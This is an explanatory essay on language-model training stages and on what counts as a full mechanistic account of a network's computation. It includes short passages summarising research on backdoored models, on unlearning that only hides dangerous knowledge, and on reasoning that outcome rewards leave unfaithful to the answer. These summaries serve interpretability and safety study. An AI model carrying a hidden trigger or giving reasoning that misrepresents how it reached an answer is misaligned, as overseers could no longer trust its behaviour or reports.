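The calculation that changes the weights is the same in each case. Suppose one copy of the exchange about Canberra comes from a forum and another from an expert whom an AI company paid to write model answers. If the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 after the question, the loss on that token is 0.51 and the slope for its score is −0.4 for either copy. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes fine-tuning on chosen answers as "no different from pre-training", apart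 from the smaller and better dataset. An engineer may leave the question's tokens out of the sum of losses, but this doesn't change the formula for the remaining tokens. Gradient descent uses the tokens, the probabilities and the current weights, none of which records whether a person meant "Canberra" as an answer. An engineer who knows whether a model's training was supervised or self-supervised therefore knows where the targets came from, but not how the trained network arrives at "Canberra".

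## How today's language models are trained, stage by stage

Today's language models go through several rounds of training, and the targets come from a different source in nearly every round. Pre-training on raw text comes first and takes longest. The later rounds, known as post-training, use example answers, preferences and rewards. Judging whether language models learn mostly without labels therefore requires numbers for how much each round counts.

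Few developers publish the details of how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training for the institute's Olmo 3 models, and the institute released the data, the code and intermediate versions of the weights. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents a newer open family from the same institute, but its five models are small and have not been post-trained, so Olmo 3 remains the better example of the full process.

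### Pre-training and mid-training

The largest Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, was pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code, several hundred times as much text as GPT-2's WebText. Every target came from the text itself, so this stage is self-supervised.

Mid-training keeps next-token prediction but changes the text. The model trains on another 100 billion tokens that mix the best of the pre-training text with maths and programming problems, questions with answers, instructions with responses, and long written-out reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues included the instructions and reasoning on purpose, to prepare the model for post-training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they ran this stage twice in parallel and merged the two sets of weights.

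Mid-training is harder to classify. Developers include worked solutions in the data so that the model learns to write them, which makes the solutions look like labels. But training also scores the model on predicting the text of the problem. It seems fairest to call the stage self-supervised, with some supervision mixed into the data.

The same difficulty comes up when developers extend the length of text that a model can handle. Few long documents contain questions about themselves, so the Olmo team added some. Software counted how often certain words occurred in a stretch of a scientific paper, and an older model, OLMo 2 Instruct, wrote questions whose answers were those counts. The software then inserted the questions and answers into the paper. Papers with these or related exercises made up 16% of the 50 billion tokens in this stage for the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters.

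Engineers call the result a base model. It continues text, so if someone types a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if the text were a quiz. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant.

### Example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on pairs of prompts and answers. Olmo 3 Think is the version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and SFT is meant to get it to do so at all. The 32-billion-parameter model was trained on about 2.25 million pairs, going through them twice.

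Two other language models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, generated most of the answers, and people wrote hardly any. About a third of the pairs come from a single collection of maths problems, which includes many different solutions to the same problem. People wrote some of the prompts, including about 76,000 from a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

For the programming examples, the team took problems from existing collections. QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote test cases, and software kept the solutions that passed. These answers are labels even though models wrote them, so SFT is supervised learning, and here it is also a form of distillation.

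### Preferences between answers

Preference training uses comparisons. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers turn these preferences into a reward model, and then train the language model to write answers that get a high reward. A reward model gives every answer a number $r$, and a common choice for fitting it to the comparisons is

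$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that people will prefer A with a probability of 0.73. Each human choice is a label, so fitting the reward model is supervised learning. Training the language model to get high scores from it is reinforcement learning.

Olmo 3 uses a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

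$$\ell = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(y_c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \ln\frac{p_\theta(y_r)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives the whole answer, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, and $\beta$ is a constant the engineer chooses. At the start, the model and its copy give the same probabilities, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If updates then raise the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lower that of the rejected answer by 3, the bracket is 5. With $\beta$ set to 0.1, the loss drops to 0.47.

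The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had fallen by 1 and the rejected one by 6. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so training can lower the loss while making the chosen answer less likely.

For each of the 200,000 prompts in Olmo 3 Think's preference data, the team took the chosen answer from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. They assumed that the larger model usually reasons better. Nobody compared the answers, so the word "preference" is slightly misleading.

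Olmo got worse when the team tried more SFT on the larger Qwen model's answers, but improved when they used DPO to pair the same kind of answers with much weaker ones. Its score on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 66.2 to 70.7, and a programming score rose from 75.8 to 81.9, though its score on a test of precise instruction-following fell from 83.9 to 80.6. Training on the contrast between a good and a bad answer apparently still helped when training on the good answer alone no longer did. DPO is still supervised learning, but its label marks one answer as better instead of supplying the text to imitate.

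### Rewards that a program can check

In the last stage, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. For maths, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests. For instructions such as a word limit, functions check whether the answer complies. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes the method's central role since 2024 partly to the fact that software can check the outcome of many reasoning tasks.

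Olmo 3's method builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones.

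Apart from some safeguards that limit the size of an update, the slope is the cross-entropy slope multiplied by the advantage. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.6, the slope for that token's score would be −0.4 in ordinary next-token training. With an advantage of 0.75 for a right answer, it becomes $0.75 \times (-0.4) = -0.3$. With an advantage of −0.25 for a wrong answer, it becomes $-0.25 \times (-0.4) = 0.1$. A sensible step in a wrong answer gets the same advantage as the mistake that made the answer wrong.

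This is neither supervised nor unsupervised learning in the usual sense. The reference answer to a maths problem is a label, but training uses it only to compute the reward and doesn't show the model a solution to copy. The reward also carries very little information. A pass-or-fail check gives at most one bit for a whole answer, and answers in Olmo 3 averaged 14,628 tokens.

About a fifth of the 104,869 prompts were general chat, for which the rewards came from another language model instead of a strict check. That model, Qwen 3 32B, graded each answer between 0 and 1, with a reference answer for comparison in some cases and without one in others.

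Because the reward usually depends on the outcome, the model may reach the right answer for reasons its written reasoning doesn't reflect. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests this by cutting the reasoning off at different points and measuring how much the model's probabilities for the possible answers change. If they hardly change, the model didn't need the missing text. The study concludes that outcome rewards alone don't ensure that the reasoning affects the answer, and it tries adding rewards that directly target this effect.

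### Mostly, by what measure?

The table covers Olmo 3.1 Think, the 32-billion-parameter model after an extended run of reinforcement learning. The GPU-days are calculated from the running times that Ettinger and colleagues report, where one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day. The shares exclude preference training.

| Stage | Data | Source of targets or rewards | GPU-days | Share |
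|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens | the text | 40,700 | 80% |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, in each of two runs | the text, including exercises | 1,540 | 3% |
| Long documents | 100 billion tokens | the text, including exercises | 1,020 | 2% |
| SFT | 2.25 million examples | mostly other models | 1,540 | 3% |
| Preferences | 200,000 pairs | a stronger and a weaker model | about 50 per run | small |
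| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts | programs and a judge model | 5,820 | 12% |

Measured by data, language models clearly learn mostly without labels. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for the 7-billion-parameter model: 5.93 trillion in pre-training, 150 billion in mid-training and the long-document stage together, and 45 billion in post-training. Post-training is 0.7% of the total. Even if all the mid-training tokens counted as labelled, 97% of the data would still be unlabelled. For another open model in the same study, post-training is only 0.3% of the total but mid-training is 28%, so the unlabelled share depends more on how one classifies mid-training.

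**By compute**, it is also true of Olmo 3, but the margin is shrinking. The first version of Olmo 3 Think was trained with reinforcement learning for about five days. The team then continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and stopped because it ran out of computing resources, not because the scores had levelled off. If the first run also used 224 GPUs, which fits the hardware the team describes, the extension raised reinforcement learning's share of GPU time from about 2% to 12%.

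This share is smaller when measured in calculations instead of GPU time. During reinforcement learning, 20 of Olmo's 28 machines generated answers and 8 updated the weights, and these 8 spent 75% of their time waiting. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and SFT, but 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, 12% of the GPU time accounts for about 6% of the calculations.

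Other developers' reports show how much the answer depends on what they count. In *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), a report from October on a model that operates computers, reinforcement learning accounts for 33.6% of the compute, SFT for 51.2% and mid-training for 15.2%. These shares exclude the pre-training of the base model. A standard estimate, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also uses, is

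$$C \approx 6NT$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of training tokens and $C$ the number of arithmetic operations. For a model with 4 billion parameters, like this one, pre-training on just one trillion tokens would take $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. That is three times as much as all the reported stages together.

*Thomson* (2026), an August report on a model built by further training of an existing one, puts reinforcement learning for the larger version at about $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ operations. An eighth of those went into running the models that judged the answers. By the formula above, pre-training Olmo 3's largest model took about $1.06 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly five times as many as the reinforcement learning in *Thomson*.

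According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on a marketing blog, the coding company Cursor disclosed that its model Composer 1.5 used more compute in reinforcement learning than in the pre-training of its base model. The article also claims that post-training now generally uses more compute than pre-training at the leading labs, but one coding model doesn't establish that.

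Better evidence on the leading labs is scarce. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL environments and RL for science*, write that the major gains in capability now come from increasing the compute for reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning, but one supplier's business doesn't show how developers divide their computing budgets. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning "thin". The shift toward reinforcement learning is clear enough, but describing training as "mostly pre-training" may already be wrong for some models, and outsiders can't tell which ones.

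The small stages change behaviour far more than their share of the data suggests. Mid-training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's combined maths score from 23.5 to 59.8, with less than 2% as many tokens as pre-training. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger model scored 43.8 as a base model and 95.6 after SFT, but the two scores come from different test suites, so the size of the jump is only a rough guide. The extended run of reinforcement learning raised the score on a hard instruction-following test from 47.6 to 68.1 and a safety score from 68.8 to 83.6.

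Scores on knowledge tests changed little after SFT. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, the model scored 85.3 after SFT and 86.4 at the end of training. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, its score fell from 33.1 to 30.9. So post-training largely determines whether the model follows an instruction, refuses a request or reasons at length before answering, while most of its factual knowledge seems to come from earlier training. But it makes little sense to assign each stage a percentage of the model's behaviour, because each stage depends on the ones before it.

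### Does post-training add abilities?

A jump in a test score can mean that the model learned something new or that it started using an ability it already had. Ettinger and colleagues describe post-training in both ways. They want a base model from which post-training can easily "elicit" skills, and they also say that preference training expands the model's reasoning beyond what SFT can provide.

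The argument that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities starts from the fact that it can reward only answers the model already writes. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will have a right answer in only 0.8% of its groups of eight, and a model that never solves it will have no right answers to reward.

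Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If training only makes good answers more frequent, the trained model should score higher with one attempt, but the base model should catch up when both get hundreds. If the trained model stays ahead at large $k$, it can probably do something that the base model can't.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning does create new abilities. It describes earlier experiments on artificial tasks such as Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Such tasks let researchers separate the basic skills from the combined skill, and pass@k rose substantially after training. The paper attributes the new abilities to improvements on sub-tasks that the model can already solve sometimes, which add up to chains of reasoning that the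 base model did not produce.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each step right with a probability of 0.3. It solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^{10}$, or about once in 170,000 attempts, so a researcher who gave it 1,000 attempts would almost certainly see it fail every time. If training on shorter problems then raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the model solves the ten-step problem about 35% of the time.

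Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. The model could already do each step, but it almost never completed the whole solution. That is a new ability to someone who wants to use the model, but someone who wants to know what training changed may see only ten steps that became more reliable.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) looks for the change more directly, by intervening on the base model of one model trained with reinforcement learning. The base model works on hard competition problems and is allowed to write as much text as the trained one. One test concerns the start of the answer, where earlier work had found that a short cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning in the Qwen3 models. Other tests check whether fixed rules can supply the useful later tokens and whether the gain comes with a loss of the base model's diversity.

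The paper concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that reinforcement learning brings "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". It also cites work by Venhoff and colleagues, who found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use behaviours that base models already have, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. This supports the view that training brings out existing abilities, but training still adds something, because choosing the right moment to check a result is itself useful.

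Olmo 3's scores give the other side some support. With more than three times as many steps of reinforcement learning on the same prompts, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and its instruction-following score rose by 20 points. But these scores don't show what the base model could have done with hundreds of attempts, so they can't settle the matter. Epoch AI makes the stronger claim that scaling up reinforcement learning lets models perform some tasks they couldn't do before, no matter how much computing they used while answering.

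Ettinger and colleagues point out that many of the base models used in this research come without their training data, so test questions may have been in the pre-training or mid-training text. If they were, rewards unrelated to whether an answer is right can work as well as rewards for correct answers, because any training signal may be enough to bring out memorized answers. The team therefore trained another set of Olmo models with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and removed the overlap between the reinforcement-learning data and the earlier training text.

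Reinforcement learning needs existing behaviour to start from, and much of its effect is to make that behaviour more frequent and better timed. But with enough training on intermediate steps, it can also produce solutions that the base model would never write in practice.

### New training, old neurons

Comparing a model's internals before and after training gives evidence that test scores can't. *Represented but misread* (November 2026) compares six base models from four developers, ranging from 4 to 12 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions. For three of them, it also tracks the change through the separate stages of post-training. It finds that post-training changes how the models read out what they represent, so a model can give a different answer after post-training even if the base model already represented the relevant information.

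In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each MLP neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so researchers can examine both what activates the neuron and what it contributes, before and after fine-tuning.

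Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pre-training. They studied models that researchers had deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when a certain trigger appears. Comparing the models before and after fine-tuning helped them locate the neurons behind the new behaviour and build methods that look for such behaviour in the weights.

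Their results on "unlearning", in which developers fine-tune a model to forget dangerous knowledge, here about cyberattacks, are consistent with this. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Fine-tuning can thus make a model fail a test even though it still contains what it needs to pass, which is the reverse of bringing out an ability that a base model contains but rarely shows.

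The finding on reused neurons is good evidence that fine-tuning can produce new behaviour from existing neurons, but each of these models was fine-tuned to learn only one narrow thing. Narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations, and mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data removes most of them. Olmo 3's post-training covered maths, programming, chat and safety together and included weeks of reinforcement learning, so it may have changed what the model's neurons do more than these experiments suggest.

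## What would count as a full account of what a model computes

Researchers can find the neurons that fine-tuning reused or changed, but a list of neurons does not by itself explain what the network computes. People who say they know what a model computes may mean that they know one of four things: its weights, its input-output behaviour (which output it gives for each input), its algorithm (the steps that lead from the input to the output), or which parts of the network carry out each step.

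### A network that computes absolute values

A network with two neurons is small enough to know in all four ways:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

One neuron multiplies the input by 1 and the other by −1. ReLU replaces a negative result with zero, and the network adds the two activations. For an input of 3, the activations are 3 and 0, so the output is 3. For −4, they are 0 and 4, so the output is 4. The network computes the absolute value of its input.

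| Kind of knowledge | For this network |
|---|---|
| Weights | input weights 1 and −1, output weights 1 and 1, three biases of 0 |
| Input-output behaviour | every number gives its absolute value |
| Algorithm | keep a positive number, flip the sign of a negative one |
| Parts | one neuron passes on positive inputs, the other flips negative ones |

A short proof shows that this account holds for every number. If $x$ is zero or positive, the neuron with weight −1 outputs zero and the other outputs $x$. If $x$ is negative, the neuron with weight 1 outputs zero and the other outputs $-x$. We can also use the account to predict how edits change the network's output. Without the sign-flipping neuron, every negative input gives 0 and outputs for positive inputs stay the same. If that neuron's output weight changes from 1 to −1, the network returns its input unchanged.

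Knowing only the behaviour is weaker than it looks, because in practice people know it from a sample of inputs. Here is another network with two neurons and seven parameters:

$$g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 10) + 10$$

It turns 3 into 6 − 13 + 10 = 3, and −4 into 0 − 6 + 10 = 4. It gives the absolute value of every number from −10 upwards. Below −10, both neurons output zero and the answer is always 10, so −15 gives 10 instead of 15. Someone who tested both networks only on numbers between −10 and 10 would think they were the same.

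### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr drew similar distinctions for the brain in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), which lists four "nearly independent" levels of description: the nature of the computation, the algorithms for it, the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed, and the hardware. These resemble the four kinds of knowledge above, with the weights in place of the hardware.

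The version that became standard has three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to today's models. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that approximate this solution. The implementation level describes how physical parts, or a model's weights and neurons, realise those representations and steps.

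An account at the computational level includes more than a table of inputs and outputs. It also explains why the computation suits the task. In one of Marr's examples, shoppers expect a cash register to give the same total whatever order the cashier enters the items in. Addition has this property, which helps explain why a cash register should add. In *Vision* (1982), Marr compared a mathematical formula for filtering an image with a piece of retina and a silicon chip that both roughly compute it. All three are alike at the most general level, though the retina and the chip have hardly any parts in common. He didn't think the levels were fully independent, since the choice of algorithm also depends on the hardware.

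The computational level is the easiest place to start with language models, because engineers wrote the training objective. Ku and colleagues describe tests of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, that were based on this objective. A model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that shouldn't matter. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The objective alone was enough to predict this kind of difference, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 counts.

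The other levels are harder to apply. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without some interpretation of a trained network, we can only call its vectors "the representations" and the whole run from input to output "the algorithm". That description fits every network, so it doesn't explain what a particular one computes.

Researchers can also disagree because they are describing networks at different levels of abstraction. Several groups had studied networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2) and reached conflicting conclusions about whether the networks all learn the same thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they all learn the same abstract algorithm, although their circuits differ.

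### When the list has billions of entries

The seven parameters of $f$ describe it completely, and with a little algebra they also explain it. The 32 billion parameters of the largest Olmo 3 model are a complete description too, but someone who read them all aloud, which would take about a thousand years at one per second, still couldn't say how the model answers a question about Canberra.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a program binary, the version of a programmer's code that a compiler has translated for a machine to run. The binary has everything the machine needs, but it lacks the names and comments that would help a person follow it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) similarly write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that they could compute and inspect anything inside a network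 that classifies images or plays Go, yet knew nobody who felt they grasped how it worked.

This is why the term "black box" causes confusion. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026), James Henry, a self-described armchair AI researcher, recalls a university event where a speaker asked who fully understands how modern AI works. The answer on the slide was that nobody does, because AIs are black boxes. Henry objects that this treats two claims as one, that people can't look inside a model and that they haven't understood what they find there.

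Lack of access limits anyone who uses a commercial model over the internet, where only text goes in and out. The company that runs the model does have access, and for Olmo 3 everyone does, since anyone can download the weights. The lack of understanding remains in every case. Henry compares this to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does.

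The interpretability gap that Barez and colleagues describe is about understanding in this sense. Publishing a model's weights therefore doesn't narrow the gap, although it lets more people work on narrowing it. The gap can widen even while knowledge grows, if capabilities grow faster.

### A chip with nothing hidden

More data about a network's insides may not help much either. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Another team had mapped all of its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the voltage on every wire. They could also compare their findings with the right answer, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

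"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a chip and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. Even a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needed is not specific to that game, because transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that any program may use. A neuroscientist who got a similar result from a brain might wrongly conclude that some cells were specific to one behavior.

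Other methods did no better. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show was directly involved in setting that brightness. Another analysis correctly identified the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory, but this contributed little to explaining how the chip processes information.

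Electrical engineers, by contrast, know that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the units that carry it out. An instruction might, for example, add the contents of two registers (small internal stores) and save the result. The adding unit is built from one-bit adders, each adder from logic gates, and each gate from a few transistors.

The experiment shows that a large collection of true causal findings can fall well short of an explanation. Researchers could judge how far short only because they already knew how the chip works, and a trained network comes with no comparable description. The experiment doesn't prove that such methods must fail. Starting a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

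### Tests for an account

Researchers have no answer key to check an explanation against, so they most often judge it by whether it is faithful, complete and short, and whether it helps people predict what the model does on new inputs.

**Faithfulness** means that the account describes what this network does, not just a plausible way to get the same answers. "It keeps positive numbers and flips negative ones" gives the right output for both $f$ and $g$ on every number from −10 upwards, but it is faithful only to $f$. We can show this with an intervention, by switching off the second neuron in each network. This makes $f$ go wrong only on negative inputs, but it makes $g$ give 16 for an input of 3, so the second neuron of $g$ can't be there just to handle negative numbers.

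Barez and colleagues turn this kind of check into scores. One of them measures how necessary a part is for some behaviour:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance without the part}}{\text{performance of the whole network}}$$

If half the test inputs are negative, the sign-flipping neuron of $f$ has a necessity of 0.5, because without it the network gets half of the answers wrong. Other scores measure sufficiency (how well the part does on its own) and specificity (whether removing it harms the behaviour being studied more than other behaviours). A transistor whose removal stops only *Donkey Kong* would score perfectly on both necessity and specificity if the researcher tried only those three games. The scores are useful for rejecting explanations, but a high score doesn't establish that a part's label is right.

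**Completeness** is how much of the model's behaviour the account covers. One common test replaces part of the network with a reconstruction based on the explanation and measures how much of the performance remains. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 5.0 without the part and to 2.3 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers 2.7 of the 3.0 points, or 90%. The missing 10% may be spread across everything the model does, or concentrated in a few rare but very important cases.

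**Brevity** rules out a printout of the weights, even though it is perfectly faithful and complete. **Prediction** is the test closest to what people want from an explanation. Barez and colleagues propose giving people an explanation, asking them to predict the model's behaviour on inputs they haven't seen, and comparing their accuracy with that of people who had no explanation. If the first group is right 85% of the time and the second 60%, the explanation raised accuracy by 25 percentage points. Such studies are slow and expensive. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers show their explanations are understandable more often than they show they are faithful, which rewards explanations for being persuasive. They also ask for stability, meaning that a finding should hold when the random seed changes or the input is reworded.

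By these standards, a full account would accurately explain everything important in the network's computation and be short enough for people to use. It is hard to make an account both complete and brief, though either is easy alone.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure this trade-off in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found from the weights that the models do this in two steps. Each number first gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and the model then copies the number it attends to most.

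Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove that a model gets at least a certain share of all possible inputs right. Without any understanding of the model, the only way to prove this is to run it on all 16.8 million inputs. Knowing how the model works makes it possible to skip most of them, but the proof then has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as it possibly could. A good explanation should therefore allow a short proof that guarantees high accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out.

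| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it runs every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the model into three paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Once we know how the model divides into paths, we only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers. This shortens the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Using the whole explanation makes the proof another 16 times shorter, but the guaranteed accuracy drops to 70%. The models' actual accuracy is unchanged, so the drop reflects what the explanation misses. Proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy for models that fitted the explanation better.

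*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which judges interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science, favours this approach because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. The approach also measures understanding with a number instead of relying on a researcher's feeling of having understood something. But the evidence so far comes from models with one layer and no MLP, and Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs led to no really new insights about these models.

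Gross and colleagues also ran into a problem that may get worse in larger models. Their explanation left many small errors that hardly affected the result in practice. But they could not explain why the errors didn't add up, so the proof had to assume that they did, and some versions guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation that a person could follow.

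### Explaining the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording had suspected something similar, based on a different argument. They suggest that, for now, people can best understand a network through its training recipe, which takes fewer than 100 lines of code for an image classifier.

The argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any short list leaves out a lot that would still improve a player's game. Everyday knowledge may be even harder to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a model that can reproduce them has to store them somehow, and a working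 description of the model has to include them.

The training recipe is useful because an engineer can use it to train a network for a new task, which she couldn't do with only the old network's weights. But knowing how a network was trained is different from knowing what it computes. If she trains two neurons to give absolute values on numbers from −10 to 10, she could in principle end up with either $f$ or $g$, since both have a loss of zero. Running the recipe determines which one she gets, but it only gives her another list of weights.

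The point about balloons is stronger against some accounts than others. A librarian can explain how a catalogue works without reciting its entries, and an account of a language model might likewise explain how the model stores and retrieves facts without listing them all. Such an account could be an explanation without being a working copy of the model, which is what Lillicrap and Kording say can't be short.

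### Is "full" the wrong goal?

Some researchers doubt that "full" means anything definite here. Simon, Kunin and colleagues write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain networks by their internal parts, do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". These researchers informally assume that activations encode variables, or "features", that layers combine these in "circuits", and that the circuits together carry out algorithms people can at least partly understand. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger CarolusRenniusVitellius describes first treating the question of where one circuit ends and another begins as a detail, then coming to see it as the real problem. Researchers can't tell whether an account includes every part unless they can say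 what counts as a part.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has one correct division into parts. A popular tool for finding features may return a few broad ones or many narrow ones, depending on its settings. Researchers often treat this as a failure to find the true features, but Williams and colleagues point out that biologists manage without a single true level of description. Biologists treat a neuron's firing as a simple event when explaining a reflex and as a complicated process when explaining ion channels. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand, a view philosophers call explanatory pluralism.

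This seems the best reply to the objection that "full" is undefined. An account can be full for a stated question at a stated level, and people can check it without first agreeing on the one true set of parts. Pluralism doesn't make every account acceptable. The false account of $g$ fails when someone switches off a neuron, whatever the purpose of the explanation. But no single finished account will serve everyone. One that is good enough for controlling a model's tone may be useless for finding out whether the model is deceiving its users.

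A full account might be well defined and still out of reach. Lillicrap and Kording consider it possible that no one will ever meaningfully understand a network trained on a complex task, or that only a superhuman AI will. Simon and colleagues, who want a theory of how networks learn, note that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world, and they accept less detail in return for insight.

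The microprocessor is some reason for optimism, because engineers say they understand it even though their usual explanation ignores most of the individual transistors. The explanation feels full because they can go down a level wherever they need to, from the adding unit to its gates and from the gates to their transistors. But people designed the chip in modules and named them. Whether trained networks have anything comparable is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about full accounts depends on the answer. Lillicrap and Kording are pessimistic. They note that a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, can summarise a gas because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique.

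Some researchers no longer aim for a full account. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that over the previous year it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems directly. Simon and colleagues see two camps in the field, an "ambitious" one that still hopes for a full explanatory theory and a "pragmatic" one that mostly wants targeted interventions.

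## Why neither labels nor raw text settle how the model computes

An engineer who trains two neurons to output absolute values may end up with either of two networks that work differently inside. Large networks have the same problem, whether their targets are labels or the next tokens of a text. Philosophers call it underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one answer. For neural networks, the argument runs as follows:

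1. Training adjusts the weights to improve a score, and the score depends on the model's outputs.
2. Many different settings of the weights get equally good scores.
3. Some of these settings carry out different computations.
4. Labels and next-token targets both affect the weights only through the score.
5. Therefore, someone who knows the training data and the objective doesn't yet know what the trained model computes.

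### Two inputs that always agree

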